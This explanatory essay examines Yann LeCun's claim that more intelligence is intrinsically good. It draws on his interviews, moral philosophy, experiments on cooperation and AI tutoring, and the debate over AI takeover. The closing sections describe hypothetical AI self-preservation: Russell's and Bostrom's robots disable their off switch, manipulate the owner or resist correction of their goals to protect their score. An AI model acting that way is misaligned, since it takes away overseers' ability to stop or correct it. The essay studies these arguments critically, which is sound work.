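# Yann LeCun's claim that more intelligence is intrinsically good

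## What does LeCun claim, and what does "intrinsically good" mean?

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s and 1990s, he developed convolutional neural networks, a design for recognizing images, and banks used a system based on it to read checks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory. He left in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. He is also a professor at New York University.

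LeCun believes that increasing the amount of intelligence in the world, in people or in machines, is intrinsically good. He sets that belief against warnings that advanced AI could end humanity. In outline, the worry is that a machine able to plan better than people do, with a goal its makers did not intend, could take control and keep it. In the worst case everyone dies; in others people survive but no longer decide their own future. Hinton and Bengio both take the danger seriously. LeCun does not, and his answer to a reporter who asked whether AI could become smart enough to threaten humanity supplied the headline for TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*

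### The claim and its history

LeCun stated the claim most fully in a podcast interview of 15 December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), when explaining why he would start a company at 65. He said that increasing the amount of intelligence in the world is intrinsically good, and that a shortage of intelligence holds the human species back. He wants the added intelligence to be "at the service of humanity", or of the planet. He acknowledged that there are dangers and described them as problems of engineering and politics.

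LeCun adds that intelligence should serve people, which he would not need to say if intelligence always did good. He may have meant this as a forecast, since he expects machines to serve people. Even so, when he calls more intelligence good, he has in mind intelligence that works for them.

LeCun held this view before he used the words "intrinsically good". For years he has talked about amplification, his idea that AI assistants will make each person more knowledgeable, creative and capable. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023), a debate for the French magazine Le Point, contains an early version. In it, LeCun predicted that everyone would have a staff of intelligent machines, some of them smarter than the person they work for, and that the result would be a new Renaissance. He also rejected the comparison between AI and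 nuclear weapons, arguing that people design AI to make people smarter and nuclear weapons to kill them.

He made the same point on X in the autumn of 2023, in posts that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts as a dataset. He wrote that nuclear weapons destroy complexity and AI increases it. In another post, he acknowledged that a person can believe in "the intrinsic value of technological progress and economic growth" and still want regulated markets. When somebody warned that people who value intelligence above all other human qualities are going to have a bad time, LeCun replied that they would have a great time. He doesn't call intelligence itself intrinsically good in any of these posts, though he comes close in the last.

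LeCun made the grandest version of the claim in an address to the UN Security Council while he was still at Meta. The newsletter svgn printed the whole speech in *By amplifying human intelligence, AI may bring not just a new industrial revolution*. LeCun told the Council that AI would make people better informed and more productive, help with climate change and cancer, and perhaps bring "a new period of enlightenment for humanity". For this to happen, he said, foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses, would have to be free and open source, and data centers around the world would have to share the work of training them. He also expected machines to surpass human intellectual abilities, probably within a decade or two. He said these systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", with guardrails shaping their conduct much as unbreakable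 laws would shape ours.

By the time LeCun left Meta, the claim had become something like a personal creed. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a lunch interview that the Financial Times published in January 2026, Heikkilä asked him what he wanted his legacy to be. He immediately answered that it should be increasing the amount of intelligence in the world. This time he gave reasons, saying that with more intelligence there is less human suffering, people make more rational decisions, and they understand more of the world and the universe.

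He was more sober in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said an amplifier for human intelligence was more interesting to build than a mind that surpasses people in every domain, though he thought the latter would come too. He cited economists' estimate that AI would add perhaps 0.6 percent a year to productivity, the wealth that people produce per hour of work, and called it "actually quite big". That compounds to about 13 percent over twenty years, which is welcome but well short of a renaissance. He expected no single moment at which the economy takes off. He thought AI would make people smarter and more rational "if it's deployed in the proper way". He considered whether the gains reach everybody to be a political question that has nothing to do with technology.

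### What he means by intelligence

Asked for definitions at the start of the Le Point debate, LeCun told Grallet and Pons that intelligence means being able to perceive a situation, plan a response and act so as to achieve a goal. He has held roughly this view for a long time. *Towards Human-Level AI*, an old set of his New York University lecture slides, describes a more intelligent organism as one that better predicts the world and the consequences of its actions, including rewards, and so picks the best action. "Best" presumably means best in the organism's own judgment. In New Delhi he put more weight on learning, saying that an intelligent creature picks up new skills quickly and can manage some tasks the first time it meets them.

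These definitions don't specify the goal. A doctor working out a treatment and a swindler working out a fraud both perceive, plan and act, and if the swindler does these things better, the swindler is more intelligent. The definitions don't require feelings either. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, LeCun's opponent in the debate, distinguished intelligence from consciousness, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, and pointed out that a program can beat every human at Go without enjoying the win. LeCun expects machines that plan toward goals to have some equivalent of emotions eventually, because he thinks emotions are largely anticipations of good or bad outcomes. But he already considers a Go program intelligent, whether or not it has feelings.

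The word "amount" is also awkward, because LeCun himself insisted in New Delhi that intelligence is a collection of qualities that no single scale can measure. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the senior Google executive James Manyika, LeCun argues that no intelligence can be completely general and that evolution fitted human intelligence to the narrow task of survival. If this is right, there is no total amount of intelligence to increase. The natural solution is to read him loosely, so that the world has more intelligence when people or machines can work out how to get what they want in more situations. On that reading, whether more intelligence is good depends a great deal on what they want.

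### Good in itself, good by nature, or good in use

In philosophy, a thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself, apart from anything it leads to, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it helps bring about. Money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value, and pleasure is the least disputed example of something with intrinsic value. Many things have both. For example, a person may enjoy understanding astronomy, use it to navigate, and think the understanding worth having even without those benefits.

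In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. W. D. Ross used a similar test in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He asked readers to imagine two states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, and the same share of pleasure going to the virtuous, but with people in one understanding far more about nature and its laws. He thought nobody could doubt that the universe with more understanding was better, so he listed knowledge as good in itself, alongside virtue, pleasure and the just distribution of pleasure.

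Ross's argument about knowledge doesn't quite show that **intelligence is valuable even if nothing comes of it**, which is how LeCun's claim could be read. Knowledge is something a mind has achieved, while intelligence, on LeCun's definition, is an ability to achieve things. A machine could plan superbly and yet spend its whole existence arranging gravel, benefiting nobody and feeling nothing. People do admire skill for its own sake, so the world may be slightly better for containing such a machine, though it is hard to feel strongly about it.

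The view that intelligence is intrinsically good does not answer the extinction warnings. If machines replaced people, the world might contain more intelligence than it does now, and someone who valued nothing else for its own sake would then have to call the change an improvement. Someone who, like Ross, recognized several intrinsic goods could call extinction a catastrophe, but only by appealing to the other goods. LeCun shows no sign of welcoming a world without people, and he talks constantly about what intelligence will do for them.

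Outside philosophy, "intrinsically" often means "by its very nature", as when someone calls a job intrinsically dangerous. On that reading, LeCun's claim would be that **intelligence leads to good whoever has it and whatever their goal**. The extinction warnings would then be wrong, since a superintelligent machine would do good simply by being superintelligent. This is a very strong claim, and Immanuel Kant denied it on the opening pages of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that intelligence, wit and judgment are good in many respects but can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's cool head makes the villain more dangerous. LeCun's own definition also counts against the claim, because if intelligence is the ability to reach a goal, more of it brings more success at reaching goals, including vicious ones.

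LeCun's own statements also suggest that he doesn't think intelligence is good no matter who uses it. He told Harari that some countries are probably designing AI to control people. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he conceded that bad people will do bad things with AI, and said the defense is that good people will have AI at least as capable. That reply makes sense only if intelligence does harm when bad people use it.

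This leaves the more modest claim that **more intelligence usually does good when it serves people**, and nearly every reason LeCun gives supports only that. Less suffering and more rational decisions, the first two benefits he listed for Heikkilä, are results of intelligence. Ross would have counted the third, a better understanding of the universe, as good in itself, but even then intelligence is the means of getting it.

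LeCun's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast is the best evidence of how he uses the word "intrinsically". He says humanity's mistakes come from a lack of intelligence or knowledge, so making people smarter can only improve things. He compares this to public education, books and the internet, and calls the internet a good thing "intrinsically". He adds social networks, "if you run them properly", and says such things help spread information and knowledge. A philosopher would call every item on that list instrumentally good. LeCun probably uses "intrinsically good" to mean something like "good in general, leaving aside misuse", as many people do.

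His favorite historical comparison, the printing press, works the same way. He told the podcast that it helped bring about both the Enlightenment and two centuries of religious conflict in Europe, and that nobody today would say its overall effect was negative. This judgment weighs good results against bad ones, and other people can check it against the historical record.

LeCun also relies on a view of human nature. When Fridman suggested that people are fundamentally good, and that AI that makes them smarter therefore empowers the goodness in them, LeCun agreed and added that many "doomers" are doomers because they lack this faith in people. The argument needs some premise like this, because helping people reach their goals isn't good if the goals are bad. If most people have decent goals, more intelligence should mostly do good. But the premise is only about people, so it gives no reason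 to expect good behavior from a machine with its own goals, however intelligent it is.

### From the value of intelligence to the dismissal of extinction risk

Some critics of the extinction warnings doubt that machines will ever match people. LeCun cannot take that way out. He regards most forecasts of superhuman AI as far too early, but he told Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He needs a reason to think that people will be safe when that happens. Put together from his various statements, the argument runs like this:

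1. More intelligence usually makes people better off, provided that it serves them.
2. Machines will one day be more intelligent than people.
3. Those machines will serve people.
4. So the arrival of such machines will make people better off, and fears of extinction are misplaced.

People who warn about extinction can accept that intelligence is useful when it serves us, and most of them expect machines to become very intelligent. They doubt or deny that those machines will serve people, and even well-founded praise for intelligence does not settle that disagreement.

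Suppose that building superhuman AI brings a gain of size G if it goes well and a loss of size L if it ends in extinction, and let p be the probability of extinction. The expected value of building it is positive only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that p must be smaller than G / (G + L). If the loss is a thousand times as large as the gain, p has to stay below about one in a thousand. LeCun's case for the value of intelligence is a case that G is large, which raises the level of risk worth accepting but is not evidence about how large the risk is. The word "usually" in the first step does not help either, because something can turn out well nearly every time and still carry a small chance of extinction.

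LeCun relies on two further premises for the size of p. The first is that **intelligence brings no wish to dominate**. In the Le Point debate, he said that future AIs may be smarter than us but will serve us and "have no desire to dominate humanity". The second is that **safety is ordinary engineering**. He argues that designers will build in guardrails and improve them by trial and correction, as they did with jet engines. On X he called AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "an iterative process of refinement", and he expected customers and regulators to press companies to get rid of systems that are not aligned.

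The two premises support each other, but neither implies the other. A machine with no drive to dominate could still do enormous damage if its designers gave it a badly chosen goal, so LeCun's argument also depends on good engineering. If he is wrong about dominance, the engineers' job is much harder, because their guardrails would have to work on a system that is looking for ways around them.

Even if both premises are true, they don't settle whose orders an obedient superintelligence would follow, and this worries LeCun most. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems is "a much bigger danger than everything else", because a few companies would control what everybody reads and hears. His remedy is open-source AI, which would let people everywhere build assistants that reflect their own languages, cultures and politics. It would also give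 people who mean harm access to capable AI, but LeCun trusts that they will not have better technology than everybody else.

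## Does more intelligence make people better off?

The first step of LeCun's argument, that more intelligence usually makes people better off, has a good deal of historical support. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that printing made books cheap, which gave far more people a reason to learn to read. He credits those readers with modern science, democracy, and the American and French revolutions. Schools also support the claim, and hardly anyone thinks a country would be happier if fewer of its people could read.

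LeCun expects AI assistants to do for everyone what a good staff does for a manager. In the Le Point debate, he told Grallet and Pons that he tries to work only with people smarter than himself, and that a clever assistant should make people feel empowered, as a car more powerful than its driver does. The comparison with staff holds as long as the boss can tell good work from bad. A professor can usually judge a brilliant student's work or ask a colleague who can, but someone who can't judge an AI assistant's advice has to trust the assistant.

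### The case from cheap expertise and better lives

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, makes a similar case in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter in his newsletter from early 2024. He argues that human intelligence is expensive because it costs so much to feed, raise and train a skilled person. AI could make intelligence cheap, so that nobody need worry about a huge bill for seeing a doctor or tutoring a child. This is probably the best practical argument on LeCun's side, because people who cannot afford experts now would gain the most.

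Ng's question is less useful as a test of whether AI is safe. He defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions, so his definition already includes the word "good". He also offers only two answers. Most people would say the world is better off with more energy than with less, but an engineer couldn't use that answer to judge whether a particular reactor will melt down. Ng concedes that people can use intelligence for evil purposes and that AI raises problems about jobs and sharing the wealth, but he thinks the benefits are much larger.

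In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appealed to social science findings that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work, earn more, live longer and report more satisfaction with life. He concluded that AI could improve all these outcomes by augmenting human intelligence. The correlations are real. For example, Calvin and colleagues, in a 2017 paper in the BMJ, followed some 65,000 people who had taken an intelligence test in Scotland in 1947, at about age 11. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a 25 percent lower risk of dying of coronary heart disease by age 79.

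But some of the advantages on Andreessen's list depend on being cleverer than other people. A clever applicant gets the job ahead of a less clever one, and making both cleverer does not create a second job. Health is different, since one person can be healthy without making anyone else less so. The larger problem is that these studies measured people's own abilities, while Andreessen applies the results to people who have access to a machine's abilities, and owning a chess program doesn't make someone a better chess player.

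### What happens in more intelligent groups

Comparing individuals also can't show what happens when everyone in a group is more intelligent. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this in the laboratory in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave university students a Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns, and sorted them into sessions of higher and lower scorers without telling them why. Two days later the students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

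The payoffs made patience worthwhile. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 12. After each round the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing with the same partner, so a player could expect three more rounds. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained 2 points immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the defector lost 23 points in every later round, or about 69 in total.

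Proto and colleagues' 2017 working paper covers 792 students across all the games and groupings they tried. They report that higher and lower scorers started out cooperating at similar rates. With practice, the higher scorers reached between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40 percent. The lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a good arrangement for two extra points.

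This supports LeCun, since players who pursued their own interests more skillfully also made their partners better off. The result isn't evidence that they were kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the economists cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session of high scorers.

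The design also leaves out how cooperation affects people who weren't playing. The experimenters supplied the points, so nobody else could lose when the players cooperated, but outside the laboratory somebody often does. Companies that fix prices, for example, are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another, and a cartel of shrewd, patient managers will hold together longer at its customers' expense.

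Later experiments by overlapping teams give some idea of how higher scorers treat people unlike themselves. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared mixed groups with groups separated by score. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall. Lower scorers gained, but higher scorers did worse than they did among themselves and adopted harsher strategies. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) revealed information about the players' intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because higher scorers trusted partners of lower ability less. In a game where the two players preferred different outcomes but the difference at stake was small, higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred. Higher scorers might treat an outsider with nothing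 to offer worse than they treated these partners.

### Harari's objection: power without wisdom

Harari raised the main objection in his Le Point debate with LeCun. He argued that people have always found it easier to manipulate things than to understand them. For example, they can dam a river long before they understand what the dam will do to the ecosystem. He expects people to make the same mistake with minds. He thinks governments, companies and armies will want to enhance the intelligence and discipline they need but will take far less interest in compassion, which could produce very capable people who lack it.

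LeCun can answer the first example with his definition of intelligence. Foreseeing what a dam will do to a river takes intelligence, so the builders who failed to foresee it had too little. Harari's disciplined soldiers without compassion are a harder case for LeCun, because such soldiers need not lack intelligence.

Harari also argued that people may not survive to learn from their mistakes with AI. Industrial societies learned how to govern themselves partly through Nazism, Communism and two world wars, and in his view humanity survived only because its technology was too weak to destroy it. LeCun replied that people could say the same of every technological revolution, including printing. Harari's argument is stronger, because the people who now judge printing a success are descendants of those who survived the religious wars it contributed to. Past recoveries are weak evidence about a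 technology that could prevent recovery. Harari asserted, but did not show, that AI is such a technology.

Harari then asked whether people design AI to make others smarter or to control them, and said the answer depends on the country. LeCun replied that countries that use AI for control will "inevitably fall behind", as the Ottoman Empire did after it prohibited printing, and suggested that something similar might happen to China. Harari called this wishful thinking. He said Nazi Germany was ahead of the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and defeated France in 1940 even though the economic balance favored France and Britain.

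LeCun's Ottoman example fits poorly because he says the Ottomans rejected a technology, whereas a government that uses AI to watch its citizens has adopted one. He weakened the example himself a year later on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he said that the ban on printing applied only to Arabic and served partly to protect the powerful guild of calligraphers. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), doubts that the evidence supports a ban at all. China also does not seem to be falling behind, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones.

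Harari's example also has a weakness, since Germany drove out many of its best physicists and lost the war, roughly as LeCun would predict. But defeating Germany took almost six years and tens of millions of deaths. The V-2 rocket did little to help Germany win, and more people died in the forced labor that produced it than in its explosions. Even if regimes that use technology for control always lose in the end, they can do enormous harm first, and LeCun's reply doesn't address what happens to the people who live under them.

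Harari imagined a subtler version of the problem in democracies, where an assistant serves its user well 95 percent of the time, earns complete trust, and occasionally nudges the user's politics in the direction its owners want. LeCun accepted that very bad things could happen if the people in control had bad intentions. He proposed following Wikipedia's model, with huge numbers of people building and checking AI systems in the open.

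### Is it enough that most people are good?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) that raising people's cognitive ability without improving their morals could be disastrous. They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but the argument applies just as well to a capable AI assistant. They noted that harming people is easier than helping them, since one person can kill many people in a moment but rarely has the chance to save as many. Scientific progress makes the means of mass killing cheaper and simpler, and cognitive enhancement speeds up that progress and increases the number of people who can use the results. A handful of malicious people could then endanger everyone. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement, by biological means if they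 prove safe and effective, must accompany cognitive enhancement.

The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of people able to cause one, even if each person is no more likely to do so. If n people each have an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, a thousand capable people create a risk of about 0.1 percent a year, and a million create a risk of about 63 percent.

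LeCun's premise that people are fundamentally good may well be true of nearly everyone, but their good intentions help only if they can stop the rest. In the calculation, the catastrophe happens even if 999,999 people out of a million behave perfectly all year.

LeCun partly recognizes this. He told Fridman that some "doomers" distrust the institutions that are supposed to make people behave properly, which suggests that his own argument depends partly on those institutions. But in the Le Point debate he recalled that Facebook had asked governments in several democracies what content it should allow, and only the French government responded. Answering that question is much easier than working out how to keep a weapon away from one person in a million.

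The philosopher John Harris replied to Persson and Savulescu in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He objected that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom, and with it any credit for doing right. He also argued that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs and bad reasoning, so better thinking is a kind of moral improvement. Racism, for example, depends partly on beliefs that education can correct. Harris added that people need more science, not less, to protect themselves against disease and other disasters.

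Harris argues persuasively against letting governments adjust people's consciences, which few people would want. He is less persuasive about the danger, because someone planning mass murder may already have the chemistry right, and better reasoning would improve the plan. His point about protection is stronger, but it holds only if defenders can keep up with attackers. LeCun makes the same assumption when he says that good people's AI will hold off bad people's.

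### Does AI make people more capable?

All of this assumes that AI makes people smarter. LeCun's word "amplification" can mean that people achieve more while a machine helps them, or that they become more able themselves. Andreessen's evidence about healthier and longer lives concerns people's own ability, as does the comparison with schooling. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by giving people AI for a while, then testing them without it.

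Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutor that gave hints and held back answers, and a control group had no AI. Both AI tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. During practice, the chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Many of them had simply asked the chatbot for answers. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, including the strongest students.

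Greg Kestin and colleagues taught two physics lessons to 194 undergraduates at Harvard (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). Each student took one lesson at home with a tutor built on GPT-4 and the other in a class where students solved problems together with an instructor's help. On tests taken right after the lessons, students scored roughly 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations higher with the AI tutor, a very large effect in education. The tutor encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, and according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, Kestin supplied it with the feedback notes he had written for the class. The result is impressive, but it comes from two lessons with immediate tests, and a good teacher had prepared everything the tutor used.

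Results from newer trials of unrestricted help mostly match the Turkish one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three GPT-5 experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the most careful experiment, 585 people who had passed a short pretest worked through 11 fraction problems, with or without an assistant that already had the solutions. Then everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of these and the others solved 77 percent, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, with 168 people, the AI group scored 76 percent and the others 89 percent, and the AI group gave up more often.

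How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the fractions experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about as many as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Liu and colleagues also didn't test anyone hours or days later, and a dip after about ten minutes of help may be gone by the next morning.

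Two other studies from 2026 suggest that performance with AI is a bad guide to ability without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, 111 people with AI help finished a round of a board game with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for 100 people without help. The AI group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI, and those who had done best with it tended to do worse alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. This gap is weaker evidence, because the people who asked may already have been struggling.

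The best recent evidence for amplification is from a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools, which Chung, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They analyzed the results of 770 students, who all had the same AI tutor, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. For half the students, a separate algorithm chose practice problems of suitable difficulty based on signs of progress, including their conversations with the tutor. The other half worked through a fixed sequence. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the problems and people checked them. The students with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The Hechinger Report adds that beginners gained more than students who already knew some programming, and that all the students were volunteers.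 Since every student had the tutor, the trial measures the value of choosing problems well and doesn't show whether students learn more with AI than without it.

The intelligence of the model does not seem to explain why some chatbots help students learn and others harm their learning. The harmful chatbot in Turkey and the successful tutor at Harvard both ran on GPT-4. A review of studies in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between students who used older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Models have improved a great deal since these trials, and a newer one could presumably tutor better, but it could also do more of students' homework for them.

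LeCun could reply that unaided ability hardly matters if the assistant is always there. That is a fair answer for getting a job done, and few adults still do long division by hand or miss it. But Liu and colleagues point out that people need fractions and reading comprehension before they can learn algebra or reason critically, and Bastani and colleagues note that users have to check the work of a machine that makes mistakes. LeCun's manager with the brilliant staff has to check it too. LeCun also hopes that AI will make people more rational. That means improving their own thinking, which better answers from a machine will not do if people stop working things out for themselves.

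## Would a more intelligent machine want to take control?

LeCun thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to be in charge. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argue that intelligence supplies the means of reaching a goal but not the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals their goals, including an urge to survive in even the simplest of them. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate the group and leave more offspring, which is why people find it hard to picture one without the other. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which have no such history, need not have a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

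The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported a post on X in which LeCun wrote that humans will still be the "apex species", meaning the species that sets the agenda, even after machines surpass them. In his view, the drive to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and not to orangutans, which are clever but solitary. Even among humans, he wrote, the smartest are not the ones who dominate or want to. He compared AI to a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the boss's job. In a similar post that Futurism quoted, he asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines when political, business and military leaders already have staff smarter than they are.

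That comparison leaves out much of what keeps staff subordinate. A minister's advisers need the minister's authority to get anything done, and they face laws, rivals and the risk of losing their jobs. They are also only somewhat smarter than the minister, and probably not at everything.

LeCun completed the argument in an early 2024 interview with TIME, saying that people set the goals of AI systems and that building in a drive to dominate would be "really stupid" and useless, because nobody would buy the result. That is a good reason to think no company will install such a drive on purpose. But engineers don't write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. Much of it comes from training, and language models train on text written by people, whose drives were shaped by evolution.

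The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, calls himself agnostic about extinction risk. When LeCun said that the smartest people don't want to dominate, Perrigo replied that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. A few ambitious people are enough to put everyone else under their rule, even if most clever people are unambitious. LeCun then gave the example of orangutans, which have no use for dominance, and Perrigo replied that this is why humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

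The orangutan is an awkward example for LeCun. He and Zador acknowledged in 2019 that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, and that male elephants often fight for dominance. They suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, which still favors LeCun, since machines have no testosterone. The bigger problem is that loggers and palm oil growers cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and land, though few of them wanted to dominate orangutans. If a more capable species can do that much harm while pursuing something else, a machine that has no drive to dominate could still be dangerous.

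### Intelligence that can serve any goal

People who warn about extinction mostly agree with LeCun that intelligence doesn't supply goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, along which a point's position can vary independently. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is very close to what LeCun means. His examples include a superb planner whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a highly intelligent machine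 that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine could predict and plan extremely well while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. This is his reply to the objection that a brilliant machine would realize that counting sand is pointless or that harming people is wrong. The reply is compatible with there being moral truths, and even with every fully rational being acting on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

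LeCun agrees on this point, which is another reason not to read him as saying that intelligence is good by its nature. Bostrom likewise warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have the benevolence, humility or curiosity that people associate with wisdom.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, though, and these include a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. It therefore doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Bostrom suspects that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would be easier to build, because human welfare is much harder to specify. LeCun expects engineers to choose better goals.

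### A reason to stay switched on

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent doesn't need an instinct to pursue these things. Bostrom points out that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, but many do it because trouble with the tax office would disrupt their other plans.

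LeCun debated this thesis in September 2019, after he posted the *Terminator* article on Facebook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied that one can easily build a mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In that model, if a person might switch the robot off and the robot can disable the person first, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes disabling the person. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

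Suppose, as a simplified example, that a robot earns 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if it leaves the switch alone, and 10 if it can disable the switch without losing points. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said they will add terms to the objective that rule out bad behavior, just as carmakers add brakes. In the example, any penalty above 2 points for touching the switch removes the robot's incentive to interfere. With a penalty of 3, the robot gets 10 − 3 = 7 points if it interferes and 8 if it doesn't.

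But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. If the reward is R and the chance of a switch-off is q, the penalty must be larger than q × R. When q is 0.2, a task worth 1,000 points needs a penalty above 200. Designers could deal with that by making the penalty enormous. A harder problem is that a penalty for touching the switch doesn't cover locking the door or persuading the owner to go out for the afternoon. Either would still gain the robot 2 points. Russell worries that designers who write down a fixed objective have to foresee every such case, and that a more intelligent robot will find more of them.

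Russell's model shows that a machine can have a reason to resist people without any drive to dominate, so such a drive isn't necessary. As LeCun replied, that reason depends on the machine's objective, and a suitable objective removes it. Neither argument shows how often designers will find a suitable objective in practice.

LeCun also said that the robot's interest in its own survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot that gets no more points after the task, but not of a machine that runs a power grid, because its task never ends. Bostrom argues that even a limited goal can cause trouble. He imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can check its count again to raise the probability that the count is right, and it will keep gathering resources for more checks if it loses nothing by doing so.

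Zador also objected that attacking people is usually a bad plan because people fight back. If disabling the owner brought a 50 percent chance that other people would stop the robot, the robot could expect only 5 points and would do better to behave. But this protection weakens as the machine becomes more powerful. Zador thought that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch and leave everybody alive. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

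In his exchange with Russell, LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective that turned out badly. Russell replied that the example supported his own point, because clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, and said designers must therefore be able to change it.

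Both of them were right about Facebook, but its engineers were changing software that had no plan to stop them. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, because a machine is less likely to achieve a goal if somebody replaces that goal with another. If the designers of the robot in the example noticed it disabling its switch and tried to add a penalty for doing so, the change would lower the score the robot could expect under its current objective. A robot that understood this would have a reason to prevent the correction as well.

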